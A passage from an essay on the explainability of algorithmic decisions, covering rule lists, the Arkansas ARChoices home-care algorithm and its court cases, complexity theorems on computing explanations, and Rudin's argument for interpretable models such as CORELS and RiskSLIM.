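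Even a perfect reading of the trace might not tell an applicant what she wants to know. Under the bank's three rules, her short savings and late payments led to a refusal. Suppose the bank adds a rule that the risk is high if debt payments take more than half of income, and hers take 60%. If the engine reaches the refusal through her savings, the trace contains nothing about her debts. She could save for another month, apply again and be refused because of her debts. A trace records only one route to a conclusion, and a system with thousands of rules may have many others. To find out whether a change would help her, someone has to search the rules that didn't run.

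Experiments on people support the idea that chaining itself makes explanations harder to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Narayanan and colleagues (2019) gave participants invented rules about the meals and medicines of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change in the facts would alter it. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same terms recurred, and how many new terms the rules defined for use in other rules.

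Across the different tasks, more complicated rules generally made people slower, and newly defined terms slowed them more than repeated ones did. A rule chain consists largely of newly defined terms, since each intermediate conclusion is one. The effects were clearer on speed than on accuracy, which suggests that people given short sets of rules can stay accurate by taking longer. An auditor may have time to do that, but a loan officer with a queue of applicants may not. The rules in the study also fitted on a screen, so we can't tell from these results what happens with hundreds.

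### Rules that apply because others failed

Many systems arrange their rules in an ordered list and use the first one that fits. This makes each rule look simpler than it is. Suppose rule 40 on the bank's list is "if the applicant has held the same job for two years, approve". An applicant approved under this rule might tell a friend that two years in a job is enough. But the bank reached rule 40 only because none of the first 39 rules fitted her, and those rules may cover things such as bankruptcies, missed payments and heavy debts. The bank could still refuse her friend under rule 7, even if he met the condition of rule 40.

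To state rule 40 in full, one would have to add "and rule 1 does not apply, and rule 2 does not apply", up to rule 39. If each earlier rule has three conditions, it fails when any of the three is false. Explaining one applicant's result then takes up to 39 facts, one to rule out each earlier rule, as well as the two years in the job. A single fact may rule out several rules at once, so the real number could be much smaller. Stating the rule for all applicants is worse, because there are 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18, ways to choose one false condition from each of the 39 rules. (Decision trees have a related fault, since a path through one can include questions that don't affect the answer.)

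The hidden conditions also make such lists hard to maintain. If someone at the bank moves rule 12 to the end, the wording of rules 13 to 40 stays the same, but each of them now also applies to applicants whom rule 12 used to cover. An officer who had memorized rule 30 would be wrong about which applicants it covers.

MYCIN had rules of this kind as well. Rule 86 suggests that an organism needs or tolerates oxygen if the sample is more than two days old and the answer is still "not known". The program tried this rule only after all the ordinary ones, so "not known" meant that none of them had reached a conclusion. Clancey notes that this saved the rule's author from writing out a long list of exclusions. Readers have to reconstruct that list to know which cases rule 86 covers.

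### Home-care hours in Arkansas

These problems arose together in ARChoices, an Arkansas programme that pays for carers to help older and disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), nurses employed by the state had used professional judgement to set each person's hours for about seventeen years. From January 2016, a set of rules called Resource Utilization Groups set the hours instead. A nurse asked 286 questions, and software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed weekly allowance, ranging from 6 to 81 hours across the groups. A nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move the person to another group.

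By May 2016 the change had reduced hours for 47% of the people assessed, raised them for 43% and left 10% unchanged. *Judge* (Davis, 2018), a newspaper report on the dispute, attributes these figures to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the law firm that represented people who had lost hours. Legal Aid took them from a state review. The figures don't show how large the changes were, so we can't tell from them whether people gained or lost hours overall.

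The seven people who later sued in the state courts had lost 43% of their hours on average. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every activity of daily life, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who has heart failure and kidney and lung disease, went from 48 to 21. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19, and testified that she then had to stay in soiled clothing and went without food because she couldn't prepare meals.

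Legal Aid's view that the most disabled clients lost the most was based largely on the people who had come to it for help, and people who sue are not a fair sample. But other figures in Davis's report support that view. By November 2016, one person had qualified for 81 hours and 158 people for 46, while everyone else assessed had 37 or fewer. Some clients had previously received up to 56 hours, so nearly all of those at the top of the old scale must have lost hours.

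People who asked why got little help. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for clients, takes 16 pages to set out the rules. Most of the conditions concern ordinary things, such as whether a person has pressure sores, uses a ventilator, or can get food from plate to mouth, which the nurse scored from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Yet the handout reports that Craig Cloud, who headed the responsible division, and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm, couldn't explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could. This account of the testimony comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, but it is consistent with the 2016 federal trial, where the system's designer and the state's software produced different results for the same client.

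The client was 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs. After the designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, worked through her assessment himself, the state's lawyers told the court that the software had been running the wrong calculation. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor admitted a coding mistake over cerebral palsy. The diabetes problem is more debatable because the vendor had used a version of the rules that leaves diabetes out, as New York also did. Fries didn't consider that an error, though he estimated that it had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries.

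A trace would not have revealed either problem to someone who trusted the rules. For a client with diabetes, it would have listed the conditions the software checked, all correctly applied, and diabetes would not have been among them. To notice the omission, a reader would already have to know that diabetes ought to count, which requires understanding the reasons for the rules. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, found a smaller example of the same problem. An assessor had recorded that a client, who was an amputee, had no foot problems. The answer was true, but whoever included foot problems in the assessment presumably meant them as a sign of how much help a person needs, and here the answer made the client seem to need less.

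No one could recover a justification for the last step of the chain. The rules put a person in a group, but the department chose how many hours each group would get. According to Legal Aid's handout, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. A doctor who doubts the tetracycline rule can look up what the drug does to teeth, but a client who doubted that her group needed 32 hours rather than 36 had no such source, and neither did the officials who had to defend the figure.

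Arkansas officials defended the use of rules by arguing that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, because two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of such bias in Arkansas. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract published by University of Michigan IHPI, reports both positions. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says on its website that the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool.

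Fries agreed that most people couldn't easily understand the rules but didn't think it mattered, since his washing machine isn't simple either. He argued that a more detailed system can match care to needs more closely, and that at some point people have to trust the experts who built it. This view is reasonable for a machine whose results people can check, as the owner of a washing machine can by looking at the clothes. But a client can't tell from an allowance of 32 hours whether the software handled her diagnosis correctly, and in Arkansas the department didn't notice the errors until a lawsuit exposed them. Fries had recommended that states phase in such systems gradually and leave people some room to adjust the results, but he said Arkansas had not taken the advice.

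### What the courts decided

The rulings against Arkansas are easy to mistake for rulings against rules that nobody can explain. Their actual grounds were narrower.

Ledgerwood and Jacobs brought the federal case, but Ledgerwood dropped out after winning an administrative appeal. In July 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ordered the state not to cut Jacobs's hours before the trial, but declined to block the assessment tool itself. On 1 November 2016, the court ruled on her claims under the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act. It found for her on notice and for the state on "ascertainable standards", the claim that the department lacked standards that people could find out. It dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to raise them again.

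The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the judge found the notice lacked an adequate written explanation for the cut. The hearing officer had overturned Ledgerwood's reduction for the same reason. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) announced that more than 7,000 people could rest easier, but the judgment was for Jacobs alone.

The department later added lists to its letters showing which answers had changed since the previous year, and kept using the rules. These lists give clients the facts the chain starts from, which may be enough to catch a wrong answer but would not have helped anyone catch the coding errors. Getting even that much information was expensive. The docket, Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), shows that the court awarded fees for 378.9 hours of legal work.

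The state case concerned how the department introduced the rules. Before an agency adopts a rule, Arkansas law requires it to publish a notice describing what it intends to do. The department issued a 242-page packet. The proposed rule in the packet mentioned the new system, but the notice at the front did not. A letter from Cloud told clients they would keep receiving the same services. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, because they were likely to show that the notice broke the law. The justices expressly avoided deciding anything more.

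Judge Wendell Griffen of the Pulaski County Circuit Court issued the final ruling on 14 May 2018. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that the notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in how the department assessed people. He barred the state from using the rules for anyone until it had adopted them properly. Associated Press (2018) also reported inadequate public notice as the ground. On this reasoning, a one-line formula introduced in the same way would have been just as unlawful, and proper notice would have fixed the defect without making the 16 pages any easier to understand.

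The department responded within days with an emergency rule that kept the same method. It said that without one it had no approved way to reassess clients or admit new ones. De Liban answered that nurses could go back to using their judgement, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported an email to the state's Medicaid director that ruled this out. Griffen blocked the emergency rule on 21 May. In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed with him, deciding that the department had made the emergency rule properly and had not breached the injunction, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the dispute over the original rule was largely over. As the court noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had made a new rule and Griffen's court had lifted the injunction.

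Simpler rules can be easier to follow and still take more away from people. Arkansas then moved to a technically less complex system that found 30% of the people on the programme entirely ineligible, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates involved in the dispute.

Other states have since adopted assessments from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas rules. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that Nebraska's health department credits its new tool with helping 717 more people get services. Nearly 600 others had their funding cut. More than 230 families had appealed by the end of January 2026, and the department, which decides the appeals itself, had not reversed any decisions. Legal Aid of Nebraska and other groups sued in May.

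Indiana began using an interRAI assessment in January 2026 to decide who qualifies for disability waivers, which pay for care at home. Indiana Public Media's *Lawmakers want transparency in Medicaid waiver denials* (2026) reports that denials rose from under 1% to 6%. Officials defended the rise because their own estimates suggested that about 10% of applicants shouldn't qualify. The state paused decisions at the end of August and resumed them in early October with specially trained assessors. In Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026), a spokesperson blamed differences in how case managers had carried out the assessments and expressed full confidence in the tool. The Arc of Indiana, a disability rights group, is still asking how the state uses a person's answers to decide whether they qualify.

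## Is there a mathematical limit to explaining a complex model?

More care could have prevented much of what went wrong in Arkansas, but some difficulties may remain however careful an institution is. Since about 2020, researchers have proved theorems about how long it can take to compute an explanation, how much an explanation reveals about a model, and how short a complete explanation can be. All these theorems depend on assumptions, and some matter much less for a loan refusal than they first seem to.

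### The cost of computing an answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computing it takes to answer questions about a single case. The models have yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A points card can illustrate the questions. Suppose a bank's card gives 5 points for a past bankruptcy, 4 for late payments, 2 for renting, 2 for a new job and 1 for a recent move, and the bank refuses anyone with 6 points or more. One applicant has everything except the bankruptcy, so he has 9 points.

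The applicant might want to know the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. Without the late payments he would have 5 points, below the 6 that lead to refusal, so one change is enough. Or he might want the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest facts that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are. None of his facts is worth 6 points alone, but late payments and renting together are, so two facts are enough. An auditor might instead fix some of the facts and count how many possible applicants with those facts the bank would refuse. Of the 16 possible applicants with late payments, the bank would refuse 14, because they have at least 6 points.

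For a points card, a computer can answer the applicant's questions by ranking his facts by how much each one pushes towards refusal and working down from the top. This works for any weighted sum, even one with thousands of inputs. It doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one input can depend on the others, as with moving home and changing job. Barceló and colleagues' results were:

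| Question about one case | Decision trees and diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts are a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible cases with given facts get a yes | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

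A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an *NP-complete* question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a *coNP-complete* question, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but it may take very long to establish that none exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network is harder still, because even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. A *#P-complete* question requires counting all the solutions, which is generally harder than finding one. The gaps between these classes depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

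Neural networks are hard to explain because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The unit relu(a + b − 1), from the network about moving home and changing job, gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. One can combine such units into a network that copies any logical circuit, including one that encodes a very hard puzzle. Finding an input that changes the network's output then means solving the puzzle. A few layers are enough for this. In a finer analysis, with further assumptions and limits on the weights, Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

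These results concern the worst case, and a network trained on loans probably doesn't encode a hard puzzle. Applicants also tend to care about small changes. With 60 yes/no inputs, there are only 36,050 ways to change one to three of them, and a computer can try them all in moments. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that trying every combination works for any type of model that runs quickly, as long as the number of changes stays small.

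Short sufficient reasons are harder to confirm. To show that three facts guarantee a refusal, a computer may have to consider every combination of the other 57. There are about 1.4 × 10^17 combinations, and checking a billion a second would take more than four years unless the program finds a shortcut. So a bank with a complex network can often tell an applicant about a change that would have helped, but may be unable to promise that the facts in its letter were enough to cause the refusal.

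Barceló and colleagues showed that counting is fast for weighted sums when the points are small whole numbers, as on most points cards, and that a fast approximation exists for other weighted sums. The hard entry for weighted sums therefore matters less. Neither shortcut is available for networks in general. Even an answer that is quick to compute may be too long for people to use. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason on a card with a thousand facts, but that reason might contain 300 of them. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation an explanation takes.

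### Reasons read from trees and rules

People usually explain a decision tree's output by reading the path through the tree. This can give a misleading reason even when the tree is tiny. Suppose a tree refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or late payments. It checks for a bankruptcy first, and checks for late payments only if there was no bankruptcy. An applicant with late payments but no bankruptcy follows the path "no bankruptcy, late payments". Someone who read this path as a reason might think that her lack of a bankruptcy counted against her. But her late payments were enough on their own, since the tree would also have refused her if she had been bankrupt.

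If a decision tree had 20 grounds for refusal instead of two, an applicant who met only the last would follow a path of 20 conditions, 19 of them irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that this redundancy can grow without limit, and that reasons read from rule lists and rule sets have the same problem. In their experiments, the reasons people would get by inspecting a model often included much unnecessary information. They conclude that even models widely regarded as interpretable need a program to explain them, because in most cases people won't find a shorter reason themselves. That conclusion is reasonable for a tree with 20 levels, though anyone could find the shorter reason for "x1 or x2".

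For a tree, such a program is simple. It drops one condition from the path and checks all the leaves that the applicant could now reach. If they all give a refusal, the condition was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back. After trying every condition, the program has an irreducible reason, meaning that no other condition can be dropped.

An irreducible reason isn't always the smallest. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (a way of putting out new shoots). For a plant with all four, the path through the tree checks all four. Fragrance and sympodial growth are enough for the tree to recognize it, but so are the leaves, the large flowers and sympodial growth. A program that tried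 dropping fragrance first would end with the three-feature reason, and one that started with the leaves would end with the two-feature reason. Ordyniak and colleagues confirm that finding some irreducible reason is fast for a single tree, while finding a smallest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete questions above.

Sufficient reasons are harder to find in rules than in trees. Suppose a bank has one rule refusing applicants who have late payments and rent their home, and another refusing those who have late payments and don't rent. Late payments are then a sufficient reason for refusal, although neither rule shows this by itself. In a tree, every applicant ends at exactly one leaf, so a program can collect the leaves and check them. Rules can overlap, and thousands of them can together cover all the possibilities in ways that are hard to detect. Ordyniak and colleagues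 proved that for rule sets and ordered rule lists, even finding an irreducible reason is coNP-hard, and that this remains true when each rule is limited to a small, fixed number of conditions. The same is true of a forest, in which many trees vote, even if each tree is very small.

The order of a rule list can also make a fact look relevant when it isn't. An earlier version of the analysis, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024), includes this list:

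1. If x = 1 and y = 1, the output is 0.
2. Otherwise, if x = 0 and z = 0, the output is 1.
3. Otherwise, if y = 0 and z = 1, the output is 0.
4. Otherwise, the output is 1.

When x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, the third rule applies. Because y = 0 blocks the first rule and z = 1 blocks the second, y and z are a sufficient reason. Someone explaining why the first rule didn't apply might mention that x was 0, but x is irrelevant.

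Despite the hardness results for rules, Ordyniak and colleagues also showed that a smallest reason is fast to find when the number of rules is small, however many facts a bank holds on each applicant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that programs compute irreducible reasons efficiently in practice for several types of tree and rule model, including some for which the problem is hard in theory.

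A single decision can also have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 for a decision tree's output on one image of a handwritten digit, and some of them had very little in common. An institution that gave only one of these reasons would be telling the truth, but it could leave out facts that appear in most of the others. An applicant might correct everything she thought was unfair in her refusal letter and still be refused because of other facts.

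For trees, there are at least two good ways to deal with this. A program can quickly find the necessary facts, which appear in every sufficient reason, and the relevant facts, which appear in at least one. For the orchid, sympodial growth is necessary because it is in both reasons, and the other three features are only relevant. A program can also list every minimal change that would flip the output. It checks each leaf of the tree with the opposite output, records the conditions on the path to that leaf that the case doesn't meet, and discards any list that contains a shorter one. For the orchid, the minimal changes are to sympodial growth alone, to fragrance and the leaves together, or to fragrance and the large flowers together. An applicant refused by a tree could therefore receive a complete list of such changes, though it might be long.

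### How much an explanation reveals

A computer with unlimited time could answer all these questions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ignore computing time and ask what people can learn about a model from a perfectly calculated explanation.

Günther and colleagues start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. For example, she may know only that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. When she learns her output, she can discard every function that would have given a different one, and when she gets the explanation, she can discard every function with a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if it makes the set of remaining functions less complex.

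Their measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random noise. Pick n cases at random, give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average match over many repetitions is the *Rademacher complexity*:

R(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If a set of models can match any labels, knowing that a model belongs to the set doesn't help anyone predict what that model does in other cases.

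An explanation might consist of the slope of the score at the applicant's present income, meaning how fast the score changes as her income rises from there. If the recipient knows that the score is a straight line, one point and the slope determine the whole line, so only one function remains and the complexity falls to zero. But if the score could be any smooth curve, it can have that slope at her income and bend sharply just beside it. The slope rules out some curves, but the remaining ones can fit random labels as well as the full set could, so the explanation isn't informative.

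By this definition, an explanation can be perfectly faithful even if the applicant learns nothing from it, such as "Your score is 0.23 because the model gave you 0.23."

The results cover several popular methods. SHAP is a feature attribution method that compares a model's average outputs when different inputs are held fixed. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "income under $50,000 and debts over half of income", along with the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same output as the applicant.

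| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | all smooth functions; all polynomials; straight lines with tiny wiggles | straight lines; functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one for each input | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
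| Anchor without exceptions | – | trees of any depth |
| Some case with a different output | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions with a limited slope, if the recipient also learns the other case's score |
| Nearest case with a different output | – | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Anchors without exceptions and nearest cases with a different output remain informative because they guarantee the output throughout a region. An anchor without exceptions is essentially a sufficient reason, and the distance to the nearest case with a different output is the smallest change that flips the output. But Barceló and colleagues found both kinds of explanation hard to compute for networks, although they studied yes/no inputs, while Günther and colleagues allow any numbers. Practical programs for counterfactual explanations usually search near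 the applicant's case until they find one with a different output, which may not be the nearest.

A bank could make a simple counterfactual explanation more useful by adding a guarantee about the model. In the loan network, the applicant's score would have been 0.13 with an income of $60,000. Suppose the bank guarantees that changing income by up to $1,000 never moves the score by more than 0.02 if the other inputs stay the same. Then the score is at most 0.15 for every income between $59,000 and $61,000, and the bank would lend throughout that range. Without the guarantee, the applicant knows only that the bank would lend at exactly $60,000.

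Günther and colleagues also suggest that the bank certify the explanation instead of the whole model, by guaranteeing that the slope changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. They call such an explanation *locally stable* and prove that local stability makes slopes informative for all smooth functions with a limited slope, though a limit on the slope alone isn't enough.

Günther and colleagues conclude that, without some assurance of simplicity or stability, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations, and they find it hard to imagine such explanations being suitable for audits or high-risk uses. This is convincing for an auditor who wants to infer from a few explained cases how a model treats everyone else, but it seems too strong for a loan applicant. If she applies again with exactly the figures in a correct counterfactual explanation, and the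 bank hasn't changed its model, she will get the loan. They anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, and reply that explanation methods are very hard to judge by looking at each explanation in isolation.

The function sets are also very broad. The set of all smooth functions includes curves that no bank would use. A trained network has fixed weights, so its slope has some limit, but that limit may be too high to help. Günther and colleagues can prove whether an explanation is informative, but they don't yet have a way to measure how informative it is, so a bank can't use their results to decide how smooth its model should be.

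### How short a complete explanation can be

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) studies completely faithful explanations, meaning texts from which a fixed program could compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A model's own weights can meet this requirement, but they are usually far too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading without a break could read about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, typically takes up 16 billion bits.

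They proved that for every input x, output y and completely faithful explanation e of the model's behaviour on x:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. If y is the correct output and the model performs well, the first term is small. L|e| is the length of the explanation in bits, calculated as its number of characters times the most bits any character needs. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, called the *Kolmogorov complexity* of y given x. The constant c is the same for all models and cases. So if the correct outputs are complex and the model is good at producing them, the explanation has to be long.

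The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces an output y. From a completely faithful explanation, a computer can work out the model's probabilities and use them to assign short codes to likely outputs. It then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to identify y. Since the explanation and the code together let the computer produce y, their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The remaining logarithmic term is mostly the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

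Suppose the shortest program for an essay takes 10,000 bits, and a language model gives the essay a probability of 2^−1000. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,970 bits, or about 1,280 characters at 7 bits each. That is less than a page, so the limit is serious only for much more complex outputs.

The inequality sets no useful limit on explaining a loan decision, because a very short program can print "decline" whatever is in the application, so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant. Even if an auditor treated ten thousand yes/no decisions as one long output, they would contain only 10,000 bits, so the inequality could never require an explanation of more than about 1,400 characters, ignoring the constant. The theorem matters for systems that write long texts or draw pictures, but it can't show that a credit score or a benefit allowance is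 impossible to explain.

Suzuki and Wang recommend designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful, and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem doesn't apply to an explanation that is right in all but a few cases. No one can calculate how complex a realistic task is, so Suzuki and Wang have to argue from experience that tasks such as writing text are too complex for short programs.

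Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, claims that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Here an explanation is another function that approximates the model, and the complexity of either is the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation that agrees with the model on every input is the same function, so it has the same shortest program and cannot be simpler. The claim is therefore true, and it would apply to yes/no decisions as well, but it follows almost directly from the definitions.

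Rao's result is also easy to misread, because a model can be much more complicated than the function it computes. The network about moving home and changing job always gives the same answer as "the risk is 1 if exactly one of the two things happened", which is simpler than the network's formula. A network with a million weights might likewise only check whether debts exceed half of income. Neither case violates Rao's result, because the function itself is simple. There is no general method for computing the length of the shortest program, so a bank can't use the result to find out whether its own model has a simple exact equivalent.

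When a simpler explanation has to differ from the model, the result doesn't determine where. The difference might affect one applicant in three, or only a combination of facts that no applicant will ever have. Rao also shows that, for functions with a limited slope, the complexity needed for a given accuracy can rise exponentially with the number of inputs. For instance, dividing each input into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations for five inputs and 10^20 for twenty. But Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region, such as among applicants similar to the one who was refused.

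Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The word "unrestricted" matters because a consumer credit regulator needs a guarantee only for the models that lenders use, not for every possible function. Whether those models need to be complex can be settled only by evidence from real lending, not by a theorem.

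### Short statements about complex models

A short statement about a complex model can be true if it leaves something out. For example, in the bank's loan network, a higher debt share never lowers an applicant's risk score if her income and late payments stay the same. Debt has a positive weight (+2.0) into unit 1, whose output raises the score, and a negative weight (−0.5) into unit 2, whose output lowers it. More debt can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This holds for every possible applicant, and an auditor could check it by looking at the signs of four weights.

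Similar reasoning shows that more late payments never lower the score and that a higher income never raises it. The auditor can establish both facts without knowing what units 1 and 2 represent. If the bank had refused one applicant and accepted another with the same income and number of late payments but a higher debt share, the auditor would know that something other than the network had caused the difference.

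In the other network, no such statement is true of moving home, because the direction of its effect depends on whether the person also changed job. A large network may also have so many routes with conflicting signs that the quick check fails even when the claim is true. The claim about debt also leaves out how much a lower debt share would help, so the bank could still refuse an applicant who had paid off part of her debt.

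## Can a simpler model do the same job?

The auditor could check the claim about debt by hand because the bank's network is so small. A bank that used only small models would avoid many of the difficulties described so far. But it might make worse decisions if small models were less accurate.

### The argument for simple models

Rudin argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building complex models and explaining them afterwards. One reason is that when data is well prepared and comes in columns with meaningful headings, such as income or past arrests, complex methods often predict no better than simple ones. Rudin saw this in a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained more by studying what their models had learned, which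 exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about it. After they corrected these and trained again, the most accurate models they found were small.

If a simple model is about as accurate, a complex one mostly adds risks. A separate tool used to explain the complex model may describe it inaccurately, and staff can't easily adjust its scores for facts outside the data. Complex models also tend to need more inputs, and as in a long rule chain, each input is another chance for a typing error. COMPAS uses over 130 factors. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of its forms would contain a mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

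Rudin thinks complex models are popular partly for commercial reasons. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to charge for a few rules that anyone can read. Simple models also take more expertise and computing time to build. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. This is easier to defend, because the reports would be useful even if Rudin were wrong about accuracy.

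After working on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This experience is extensive, but Rudin specialises in building alternatives to black boxes and admits that many organisations have no staff who could do the same.

### Rules, points and curves

Anyone can write down three rules. To find the best short list for a set of past cases, a program looks for the list with the lowest total of:

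share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty added for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Suppose a model with three rules gets 14% of a bank's past loans wrong, for a total of 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. A fourth rule that cuts the error to 13.5% would raise the total to 0.175, so the program leaves it out.

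Trying every possible list would take far too long, but a program can skip most of them. Once it has found a list with a total of 0.17, it can ignore all lists of 17 or more rules, because the rules alone would cost at least that much. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, uses theorems to discard large groups of lists in this way. In under a minute, it found the best list for criminal records from Broward County, Florida:

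1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is short enough to avoid the problem with long lists, where a rule may apply only if dozens of earlier ones don't. A judge can also see what is objectionable about it. A 19-year-old man with no record gets the same prediction as someone with ten past offences.

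Rudin reports, without giving percentages, that the three-rule list is as accurate as COMPAS and has similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS is secret but may not be complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable methods and standard machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well, for several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime. Those studies are more relevant to a bank choosing between a points card and a network.

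A program can build a points card by minimising a similar total. It uses the error term from logistic regression, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and the points must be whole numbers, say from −10 to 10. With 20 possible facts, there are 21^20 possible cards, or about 3 × 10^26. It is quicker to train an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but Rudin warns that this tends to give inaccurate cards. For example, three facts with weights of 0.4 would each get zero points, although together they add 1.2 to the score. Rudin and Berk Ustun's program RiskSLIM can find the best card, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of facts.

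People made such cards by hand long before that. In 1928 the Burgess model for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the card could see the prejudice in it, but someone still had to object to get it corrected.

An *additive model* replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(heart rate) + …

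To make a prediction, the program reads one value off each curve, adds the values, and converts the total to a probability with the same last step as the loan network. A common way to make the curves is to train many small decision trees, each looking at only one input and correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. Adding all the trees for age gives the age curve. Repeating the training on random samples of the data shows how certain each part of a curve is.

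A sum of single curves can't represent an interaction, such as the one between moving home and changing job, so the program can add terms for pairs of inputs. It fits the single curves first, ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the remaining error, and keeps the best few. A person can still read a pair term as a coloured grid with one input along each side.

### Asthma and pneumonia

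The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana (2017) explained in a keynote talk that patients predicted to be at low risk would get antibiotics at home and be told to call if they didn't feel better, while those at high risk would go into hospital.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *AUC* is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

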